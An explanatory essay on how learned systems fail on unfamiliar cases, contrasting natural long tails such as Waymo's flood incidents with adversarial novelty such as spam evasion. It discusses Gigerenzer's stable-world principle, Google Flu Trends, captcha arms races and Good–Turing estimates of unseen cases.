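# Natural Long Tails and Adversarial Novelty: When Learned Systems Meet the Unfamiliar

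## What separates a rare event from an opponent's move?

A learned system, or model, is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Spam filters work this way, and so does much of the software that steers driverless cars. Every such system will at some point encounter a case unlike its examples. This can happen by chance, because the world holds more kinds of situations than any collection of examples does, or because someone has gone looking for a case that the system gets wrong.

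On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the US road-safety regulator's record of the recall that followed. By contrast, when a filter blocks a spammer's advertisement for cheap pills, he can swap a few words, pad the message with harmless chat and mail it to an account of his own to see whether it arrives. He can keep rewording it until a version gets through, then send that version to everyone on his list.

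Both systems failed on something unfamiliar. The storm would have flooded that road even if nobody had ever built a driverless car. But the sender arrived at the spam message's exact wording because of the filter, and would have arrived at different wording if the mail company had used another one.

### The dependence test

This suggests testing whether the process that produces the cases depends on the model in use. Would the stream of incoming cases change if the model were replaced with one that has different weak points? If it would stay the same, the unfamiliar cases belong to the natural long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, and that arise regardless of the model. If it would change because someone or something is searching for inputs on which this particular model fails, the cases are adversarial novelty, and the searcher is the opponent ("adversary"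 in the technical literature). The spammer above is an adaptive opponent because he watches how the filter responds and changes his next attempt accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues studied this contest under the name "adversarial classification".

Let *f* be the model and *P* the probability distribution of the cases it receives. In the natural long tail, *P* is the same for every *f*. An opponent chooses cases in response to the model, so *P* depends on *f* and we write it as *P<sub>f</sub>*.

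After the April flood, Waymo kept its cars off certain roads in certain weather, so the cases the cars met came to depend on what the software could handle. But that dependence helps Waymo, and it doesn't affect the rain, which is what the test concerns because the rain generates the hazard.

Knowing whether an event depends on the model is more useful for predicting what happens next than knowing whether someone intended it, though intention is the more familiar test. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, separates unintentional system failures from intentional adversarial actions. The two tests usually agree, but there are exceptions. A teenager who covers a stop sign with stickers for fun acts on purpose, but he would have done the same whatever software the passing cars ran, so for those cars the sign is just another unusual road condition. An automatic search that finds and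 exploits a model's errors does depend on the model, even if nobody wishes any harm. Three consequences follow from this dependence.

The first difference is how often a failure recurs. A chance failure recurs at its natural rate. By September 2026, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). In November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, several robotaxis got stuck, and the company paused service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The timing of the floods depended on the weather, not on anything Waymo's engineers had done.

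Once an opponent discovers a weakness, the opponent controls how often it causes a failure. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a fraud against a large British bank. The bank let its cash machines work offline by storing each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine found that he could write a stranger's account number onto his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, at least two criminal trials followed, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. An accident that changed one valid account number into another and left the PIN intact would almost never happen, so the bank's earlier records would have put the frequency of this failure near zero. After the discovery, the frequency depended on how often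 the thieves chose to use the trick.

Suppose a good spam filter wrongly passes one spam wording in 10,000. A million wordings drawn at random will produce about 100 failures, but a spammer who has found one that passes can send it a million times and get a million failures if nobody notices.

Repairs also work differently. Suppose a car always fails in a kind of situation that makes up a share *p* of its encounters. If engineers teach it to handle that situation, its failure rate drops by *p* and stays down, provided the repair breaks nothing else. The repair doesn't make the next storm harder to handle. But when the mail company blocks the spammer's latest wording, it gives him a reason to look for another. The repair's value then depends on how much time, money and effort his next search takes. If it takes enough, he may give up, so redirecting an opponent can benefit the defender.

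### What past frequencies are worth

The remaining consequence is that counts of past attacks may mislead, whereas counts of past floods tell an engineer something about future floods. Brown and Cox (2011) show how in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, using deliberately simple examples. They criticize the use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed to estimate how likely a technical system is to fail.

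Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. His knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong. Another attacker, unsure of his own chances, tries whatever the experts rate as most likely to succeed. Because he follows the ranking, one generated at random would have been just as accurate.

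Both examples need an attacker who can see the defender's estimates, but a third does not. An attacker can choose plan A, which both sides expect to succeed with probability 0.3, or plan B, with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an unguarded target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The conventional analysis predicts plan B and puts all the money there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, which happens with probability 0.4. Guarding only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while guarding both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The numbers are invented and the gap is modest, but the conventional analysis is wrong to give plan A a probability of zero. The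 right figure is 0.4, because the attacker will know something the defender does not.

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had written that there is "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural hazard, since all probabilities depend on what one currently knows. Ezell and colleagues have a point, because a defender can hold a degree of belief about anything, including attackers, and Brown and Cox do not deny that one can model what an attacker might learn. The problem is that the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. A century of rainfall records is just as informative after a city publishes it, but a count of past attacks describes what attackers did against the defences of the time, and it can go out of date the day the defender acts on it.

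This calls for caution about attack statistics, but they can still be useful. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting basic design and management blunders. As long as a weakness remains unfixed and exploiting it is still profitable, last year's fraud figures may be a decent guide to this year's.

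### Rare is not the same as unstable

A few terms from statistics show why it is too simple to associate the natural long tail with a stable world and adversarial novelty with an unstable one.

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Outcomes are independent random draws from it when each comes from the same distribution and none affects the chances of the next, like throws of a die. The US Geological Survey (USGS) guide *Floods* explains that a "100-year flood" is one that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The term is misleading because such floods can strike two years in a row. The USGS assumes that these events are independent, so the chance is 1% every year, whatever happened the year before. On that assumption, someone who lives by the river for 30 years has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>).

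A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, however rare some of its outcomes are. The hydrologists Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) stress in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* that stationarity is a property of the random process, defined by its joint probability distribution (the probabilities of whole sequences of outcomes). One therefore cannot read it directly from a record. A stationary river will occasionally produce two great floods in two years, even though they look like a change in the world. Published flood levels may change because new data have improved the estimate while the river behaves as it always did, or because people have built a dam or paved over farmland upstream and so changed the probabilities themselves.

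So a stationary world can still produce many surprises. The number depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers its rare or extreme outcomes. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probabilities of these outcomes shrink so slowly that the tail as a whole still matters. People use "long tail" in a similar way for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but add up. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and that a car should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Suppose 500,000 kinds of odd situation like these make up 5% of a car's encounters, each with a probability of one in ten million. After a million encounters, the car will have met about 50,000 odd situations, but more than 450,000 of the kinds will still be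 new to it, even though the distribution has not changed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it encounters in use. It can happen without an opponent, and even without any change in the world. Waymo opened in San Antonio in late February 2026, less than two months before the flood, and when it resumed service after the recall, it started with less flood-prone cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. A model trained mostly on data from Phoenix would face a distribution shift on its first day in San Antonio, even if neither city's climate had changed. A shift can also come from paving over a river basin, which does change the world, but not in response to any model.

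An opponent causes a distribution shift in which the cases change in response to the model and move towards its errors. The distribution can still look stable for a while. If the mail company never updates its filter, a spammer who has found a wording that works has no reason to alter it, and the daily statistics may stay flat for months. They change when the company updates the filter. An analyst who checked only whether the statistics had been steady would have mistaken this for a stable environment.

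### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Engineers had a name for the contrast long before the current generation of AI. Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages, often only two to five, by which computers on a network prove who they are. These protocols are hard to get right despite their small size, because an opponent may control the network and change messages at will. The designer is in effect programming what Anderson and Needham called Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

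Anderson and Needham's best example in "Programming Satan's Computer" is a protocol that Needham published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. They introduce its flaw with the mathematician John Conway's trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, in which a player takes on two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and passes each one's moves to the other. In the protocol, a user called Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie forwards her opening message to Bob as though it had come from her, passes Bob's challenge back for her to decode, and sends Bob her answer. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. Putting the parties' names in the messages fixed the flaw, but nobody saw the need for seventeen years. Lost messages and garbled bits would practically never have produced this sequence, so ordinary use, however long, was unlikely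 to expose the flaw.

The paper uses Murphy's name, from Murphy's law, only briefly, to label the more common job of programming a computer that is more or less good. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives a sharper definition in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*. He describes Murphy's computer as one that suffers random errors and mistakes, and Satan's as one where an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again". The bank fraud shows the same recurrence.

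Machine learning researchers adopted much the same division. Hendrycks and colleagues split their chapter on robustness into a part on unusual events and long tails and a part on adversaries, and they recommend different research for each. They want tests built on extreme and simulated situations for rare events, and for adversaries they want work on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand and on defences that change while in use. The Flash Crash of 2010 is harder to place. Automated trading programs overreacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a long-tail event, but the programs' own trades helped create the market in which they were failing, so by the dependence test the crash was not purely chance.

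It is an open question whether one defence could work against both rare events and opponents. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from systems under attack ("Satan's computer") would help with systems that fail by chance ("Murphy's"), and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system built for the worst case may also cope better with bad luck. But in *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that the best way to divide a limited budget among sites at risk depends on the threat. The defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent. Their model is simple and assumes linear effects, but it shows that preparing for an opponent can mean giving up some protection against accidents.

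According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's well-known stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. A rainy city and a mailbox under attack both keep producing surprises, but it is not obvious that the principle applies to both in the same way. That depends on what "stable" means, how quickly experience covers the rare cases in a natural long tail, what a learner can still guarantee when an opponent picks the cases, and whether skill with ordinary cases, or a simpler rule, offers any protection against someone searching for mistakes. Advanced AI systems meet accidents, human opponents and the results of their own optimisation all at once, so a further question is which of the two situations theirs resembles.

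## What does the stable-world principle mean by stable?

Gigerenzer studies heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to decide with little information. In *Psychological AI* (2023), he asks why AI easily beats the best chess players but struggles with captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and why big data works in astronomy but did not predict the 2008 financial crisis or Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He doubts that more computing power will be enough. He answers that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations in which large amounts of data ...", while human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty, however much data there is.

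### From risk to small worlds

The principle comes from decision theory. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A lottery involves risk, because the buyer can know every possible result and its probability. Someone who starts a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because there is no record to work out the odds from.

The statistician Leonard Savage later supplied more exact terms. Let *S* be the set of all future states that matter to a decision, and *C* the set of all their consequences. If the decision-maker knows both sets completely, the pair (*S*, *C*) is a small world. Gigerenzer calls the situation risk if the probabilities in a small world are known, and ambiguity if they are not, as with a draw from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. In a large world, nobody can list *S* and *C* in full, perhaps because they change in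 unexpected ways. Gigerenzer holds that nobody can then construct a meaningful probability distribution, even a subjective one. Savage's theory tells people to choose the action with the best average outcome, but he thought it "ridiculous" to apply it to large worlds such as planning a picnic or playing chess.

Gigerenzer applies this division to AI, arguing that complex algorithms suit small worlds and heuristics suit large ones. This is plausible, but it conflates size with stability. Whether a world is small depends on whether someone can list everything that might happen in it, while whether it is stable depends on whether it changes. The odd situations that a driverless car meets may keep the same probabilities for decades and still be too numerous to list. A natural long tail can therefore be a large world that is also stable. A coin that someone keeps bending is a small world that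 is unstable, because its two outcomes are known but its chance of heads keeps changing.

Chess is also difficult to classify, since Savage put it among the ridiculous cases and Gigerenzer treats it as a model of stability. The two views can be reconciled. The rules of chess define every legal position, but there are far too many positions for any computer or person to work out the best line of play. Gigerenzer seems to count chess as stable because it is well defined, even though it is intractable.

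Gigerenzer draws a related contrast between two ways of testing a model. In out-of-sample prediction, developers draw the training and test cases at random from the same population, which in effect creates a small world. In out-of-population prediction, the test cases come from somewhere else, such as another hospital or next year, so the model faces a distribution shift. He counts only the second as real prediction. The contrast is a useful warning about test scores, but it groups together two kinds of distribution shift. Patients at another hospital would be the same whatever model the doctors used, whereas next month's spam depends on this month's filter.

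### Why a simple rule can win

A complex model can reproduce more patterns than a simple one, so it may seem odd that it could predict worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), explain it with a standard result from statistics. Imagine a true pattern *h* that generates the data, with random noise on top. A developer draws many samples of the same size, fits the model to each and gets a slightly different curve every time. Then:

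total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between *h* and the average of all the fitted curves. Variance measures how widely the individual curves scatter around that average, and noise is the part that no model can predict. For a curve *g* fitted to one sample and a new observation *y* at the point *x*, the expected squared error is

E[(*y* − *g*(*x*))²] = (E[*g*(*x*)] − *h*(*x*))² + E[(*g*(*x*) − E[*g*(*x*)])²] + σ²

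where E means the average over samples and noise, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

A flexible model tends to have low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, and high variance because it also fits the accidents of one sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fit the sampled days more closely. On other days, the error first fell and then rose as complexity increased, and a curve of degree 4 did best. They also invented a location whose true pattern was a curve of degree 3. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true pattern.

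The degree-2 curve's advantage depends on scarce data. With 30,000 days instead of 30, the degree-10 curve would hardly vary between samples and would do better than the degree-2 curve. Every sample also comes from the same population, so the formula doesn't involve change over time.

Change adds another source of error, as the Oxford economist Castle (2021) explains in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a mean µ, and the mean jumps to µ*. A model that still assumes µ will miss by µ* − µ on average until somebody updates it. A rule that repeats last week's value misses the jump once and then starts from the new level, but its error contains last week's random fluctuation as well as this week's. If the fluctuations are independent with variance σ² and the jump has size *d*, the outdated model has a mean squared error of *d*²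 + σ² and the rule has 2σ². The rule is therefore more accurate when the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise, and less accurate when the mean hasn't changed.

Retraining on all the data helps only slowly. If a forecaster averages 200 weeks from before the jump with 10 weeks from after it, the average misses the new level by 95% of the jump. With 50 old weeks it would miss by 83%, so a longer history makes the forecast worse here.

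Gigerenzer illustrates the point with a parent deciding whether a child should play in the river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, a dozen have had accidents falling from trees and only one in the river. Yesterday, a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The river still has fewer accidents in total, but a sensible parent sends the child to the trees, because a single report is enough reason to think the river has changed.

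### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main evidence comes from a flu forecasting service that Google ran until 2015. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are flu-related, with a delay. Google's engineers tried to estimate the current figure from people's searches. They started from 50 million search queries, tested 450 million candidate models and settled on 45 variables, which they combined in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 2007 to 2008. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, reports that the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The paper adds that correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, because forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of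 12, 13, 14 and 15.

Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. In the training data, flu had been high in winter and low in summer, and the model underestimated flu visits for months. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. This may be because people who had seen flu in the news searched for it out of curiosity. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014, then shut it down.

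Katsikopoulos and his co-authors compared Google Flu Trends with what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. They used every week with a Google prediction, from March 2007 to August 2015. On average, Google Flu Trends missed the true value by 20%, and the recency heuristic missed it by 9%.

The 9% error somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and the main comparison used the final versions, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. In a footnote, Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeat the test with the first-published figures, for the weeks that have them, and the rule's error rises to 13%, against 20% for Google. The rule also used last week's official count, whereas Google's variables came from searches. A linear regression on that count had an error of 12%,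 so having recent official data may have mattered more than having no adjustable parameters.

Simplicity alone does not explain why "same as last week" beat Google's model. The same paper tested an equally simple rule, "same as this time last year", which missed the swine flu and was off by 0.73 percentage points on average. Google's model was off by 0.38 and "same as last week" by 0.20. This fits Castle's main objection, that what matters is how fast a model adapts to change. She argues that complex models can be built to adapt, and that "same as last week" is hopeless while an epidemic is growing exponentially.

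Gigerenzer himself reports a later comparison of the rule with a neural network, two linear regressions and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. None of them beat the rule when predicting one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. The flu was no more stable in the longer test. The latest figure was out of date by then, so knowledge of how epidemics usually run was more useful. The same unstable process can therefore favour either a simple or a complex model, depending on how far ahead one predicts, and the principle doesn't account for this. The result also counts against the blunter advice Gigerenzer gave in an interview with Lewis (2023), *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, to "keep your hands off complex algorithms" when predicting a virus.

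### Three senses of "stable"

Gigerenzer uses "stable" in at least two ways. In *Psychological AI*, he writes of tasks whose rules are stable over time. In Fractal's interview, *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he calls a situation stable if tomorrow is likely to be the same as today. The dependence test suggests another sense.

A situation has fixed rules if what can happen and what counts as a right answer stay the same. It has fixed frequencies if the process is stationary, and independent cases if the same cases would arrive whatever model were in use. Gigerenzer's examples compare on these three properties as follows (recidivism means reoffending, which courts use algorithms to predict).

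| Example | How Gigerenzer treats it | Fixed rules? | Fixed frequencies? | Independent cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Stable | Yes | No, players take up new openings | No, a rival can steer towards positions the program plays badly |
| Captchas | Hard for AI | Only until designers change the puzzle | No | No, designers look for puzzles that programs fail |
| Flu | Unstable | Mostly, since the quantity to predict stays the same | No | Yes |
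| 2008 crisis | Big data failed | No, financial products and regulations changed | No | Partly, since banks acted on their own models |
| Recidivism | Ill-defined | Mostly | Doubtful, since crime and policing change | Partly, since scores affect who goes free |

None of these senses of "stable" sorts all the cases as he does. Fixed rules account for chess and Go, but they account for the flu only if the virus's seasonal pattern counts as a rule, and then "rules" just means frequencies. Fixed frequencies account for the flu and the financial crisis but make chess unstable. Independence would wrongly make the flu stable, because the virus did not respond to Google's formula, and chess unstable, because an opponent responds to every move the program makes.

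As Gigerenzer uses it, the principle does not separate situations with an opponent from those without one. His favourite example of a stable situation is a game against an opponent. Programs do well at chess and Go largely because fixed rules let developers generate as many practice games as they can pay for. Gigerenzer mentions AlphaGo Zero and Leela Chess Zero, which start with no human knowledge. Practice on that scale covers much of what an opponent might do, but not everything, since researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by searching for positions that the programs misjudge.

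Recidivism prediction shows how cases can depend on a model even when nobody is attacking it. A judge who detains every defendant with a high score never finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble, so the score shapes the later data.

### Captchas are built to be hard

Captchas are designed to be hard for machines, whereas nobody designed the flu to be hard to predict. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of captchas as an arms race. Websites used distorted text until programs could read it, then grids of photographs until programs could recognise the objects, then small games that need spatial reasoning. Leading models now solve many of those games 80% to 100% of the time.

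Liu and colleagues responded by designing 27 new kinds of puzzle around known weaknesses of AI agents, such as difficulty keeping track of something that only becomes visible over several steps. They tested candidates on models and people, and kept the kinds that models failed and people could solve. The models they tested then succeeded less than 10% of the time, while people solved nearly all of the puzzles. This is a clear case of a distribution that depends on the model, in which the website's designers are the AI system's opponents.

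How well AI does on captchas therefore depends on the type of captcha. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) cites a study from 2023, the year of Gigerenzer's article, that compared people with published attacks on common captchas. The programs were right 85% to 100% of the time and the people 50% to 85%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for GPT-5.4 on ten kinds of puzzle shown on uncluttered pages. Claude solved every distorted text but only 55.5% of the puzzles that required selecting icons in a certain order. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. People scored 94.1% and three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%, though none of the three is among the strongest now.

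Evidence on the newest models is also mixed. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes a powerful Claude model that went back and forth over an odd-one-out puzzle until the puzzle expired. But he has read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a web game made of increasingly absurd captchas, and is unsure what to believe.

Gigerenzer's remark that AI struggles with captchas was already too broad when he made it. But captcha designers can still switch to new puzzles that current models fail, whereas a chess opponent can only choose moves. Once a kind of captcha stops changing, it becomes a fixed task much like chess, and developers can train a model on it.

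### What the principle predicts for floods and spam

What the principle implies about the rainy city and the mailbox under attack depends on which sense of "stable" we use. If "stable" means fixed rules, both are fairly stable. A half-hidden stop sign still means stop, and an advertisement for fake pills is still spam however the sender words it. The principle then implies that complex models should do well on both, given enough data, so it gives us no reason to expect trouble from the spammer.

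If "stable" means that frequencies stay fixed, the natural long tail is stable as long as the climate and the roads stay the same. Complex models should then do well on average and improve as data accumulate, though they may still fail on any particular rare case. The mailbox also counts as stable as long as the spammer's current wording gets through, so anyone relying on the principle would be warned too late.

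If "stable" means that cases are independent of the system, a mailbox that receives spam is unstable from the start, even in months when the figures are flat. This is the right warning for spam, but the same definition is falsely reassuring about natural hazards. Google Flu Trends failed even though it had no opponent.

The remedies don't fully carry over to adversaries either. Gigerenzer told Lewis that to get the most out of AI, we have to make the world more predictable. Waymo did something like this when it kept its cars off certain roads in certain weather. A mail company can restrict who may send messages, but it can't stop the remaining senders from devising new ways around its filter. And "same as last week" works for the flu partly because the virus doesn't respond to the forecasting rule. A spammer who learned that a filter relied only on last week's mail could send harmless messages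 one week and exploit the filter the next.

### A first clue or a moving target?

Gigerenzer's defenders could fairly reply that this is too much to expect of one sentence, since he himself called the principle "a first clue" to what AI can do. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) say they want to map which models do better in which situations, and that the question was never whether simple or complex models are more accurate. They call this study ecological rationality and see Castle's work on adaptability as a contribution to it.

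On this reading, "stable" is shorthand for features of a situation that researchers can measure before they compare any models. The flu paper cites a review that gives this reading some support. In that review, economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for steady quantities such as government spending, less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates, and about as accurate for quantities in between.

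The stable-world principle is still open to a serious charge of vagueness. Castle notes that forecasters have no agreed mathematical definition of a simple or a complex model, and "stable" has none either. The danger is that people will call a situation stable once AI has mastered it. The notes to an El Podcast interview with Gigerenzer list translation beside chess as a place where AI works, yet languages change and most sentences have no single correct translation. Gigerenzer also concedes an exception in the other direction. Tetris has fixed rules, but insights from simple heuristics made learning programs for it faster and more effective, and he grants that such methods may apply more widely than he had assumed.

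The stable-world principle is too loose to rely on as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. It is more useful as advice to test a model on cases from another time or place and to check that it beats a prediction of "same as last week". Where there may be an opponent, someone also has to ask whether the cases depend on the model, because neither fixed rules nor steady statistics show whether they do. For a natural long tail, the most useful sense of "stable" is that frequencies are fixed, since past cases are then a guide to future ones, though an engineer can't tell from this how many cases are enough.

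## How fast does experience shrink a natural long tail?

If frequencies stay fixed, an engineer can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of case not yet in the data. If the missing mass is 2%, the next case has a one in 50 chance of being a new kind.

### Estimating the unseen

Suppose that cases are independent draws and that kind *i* comes up with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. After *n* cases, the chance that kind *i* has still not come up is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected missing mass is

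E[*M<sub>n</sub>*] = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An engineer can't work this out directly, because she doesn't know the probabilities or even how many kinds there are. Alan Turing and Irving Good found a way around the problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their method is to count the kinds seen exactly once, *N*<sub>1</sub>, and divide by the number of observations:

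Good–Turing estimate = *N*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

If a log of 1,000 road hazards contains 60 kinds that occur only once, the next hazard has about a 6% chance of being new. If any given entry had arrived last, it would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 entries. More formally, kind *i* turns up exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations. Geneticists use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

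### Why the tail shrinks slowly

The speed depends on how steeply the probabilities fall from the common kinds to the rare ones. Suppose the *i*-th commonest kind has a probability proportional to 1/*i*². The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes them 0.608/*i*². The commonest kind then accounts for 61% of cases, the tenth commonest for 0.6% and the thousandth for about six in ten million. If we replace the sum for the missing mass with an integral, we get

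E[*M<sub>n</sub>*] ≈ √(0.608/*n*) × √π/2 ≈ 0.69/√*n*

The same method gives the expected number of kinds in the log.

| Observations | Kinds seen (about) | Kinds seen exactly once (about) | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 1,400 | 700 | 0.07% |
| 100 million | 14,000 | 7,000 | 0.007% |

Each tenfold cut in the missing mass takes a hundred times as much data. The list of kinds never looks finished, because at any point about half the kinds on it have been seen only once. If a fleet of cars grows fast enough, it will report more new kinds every month even while its missing mass falls.

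If the probabilities instead fall as 1/*i*<sup>1.5</sup>, cutting the missing mass tenfold takes a thousand times as much data, and if they fall as 1/*i*<sup>1.25</sup>, it takes a hundred thousand times as much. The missing mass can also barely shrink for a long time and then fall quickly. In the earlier example of a car that meets 500,000 equally rare kinds of odd situation, which together make up 5% of its encounters, the missing mass is still 4.5% after a million encounters, 1.8% after ten million and practically zero after a hundred million.

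She can use the Good–Turing estimate without knowing which of these tails she faces. It is fairly accurate when the tail is heavy. With probabilities of 0.608/*i*², its typical error is about 15% of the missing mass after 10,000 observations and 5% after a million. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that hardly any method could converge faster for tails of this sort.

The estimate is less accurate when the probabilities fall off quickly. If each kind is half as common as the one before, a log of any length contains on average only 1.4 kinds seen exactly once. About one log in five contains none, and the estimate is then zero, which is certainly wrong. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage for every distribution. These errors matter less for safety when the tail falls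 off this quickly, because very little missing mass remains.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. A fleet of robotaxis will have seen "closed lane" in its first week if that is a single kind, but if every arrangement of cones is a separate kind, nearly every construction zone is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Ideally, two cases would count as the same kind when a model that has learned to handle one can also handle the other, but engineers seldom know in advance which cases those are.

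The missing mass is also different from the failure rate, because a cautious car may cope with a new hazard by slowing down, yet may mishandle one it has met a thousand times.

### How many miles without a death?

Engineers often have no recorded cases of a rare, serious failure. Suppose a system has completed *n* independent trials without failing. If its failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*np*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a car that has stopped correctly at 300 flooded roads may still fail at up to 1% of them.

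Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

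The missing mass formula, the Good–Turing estimate, the rule of three and the 275 million miles figure all assume that future cases are independent draws from the same distribution as past ones. An opponent breaks this assumption because he can deliberately choose cases that nobody has seen. The mileage figure also requires the car to stay the same. A software update may introduce a failure that the old version didn't have, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every update.

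### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every qualifying crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
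|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Someone injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

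The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over that distance. Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58.

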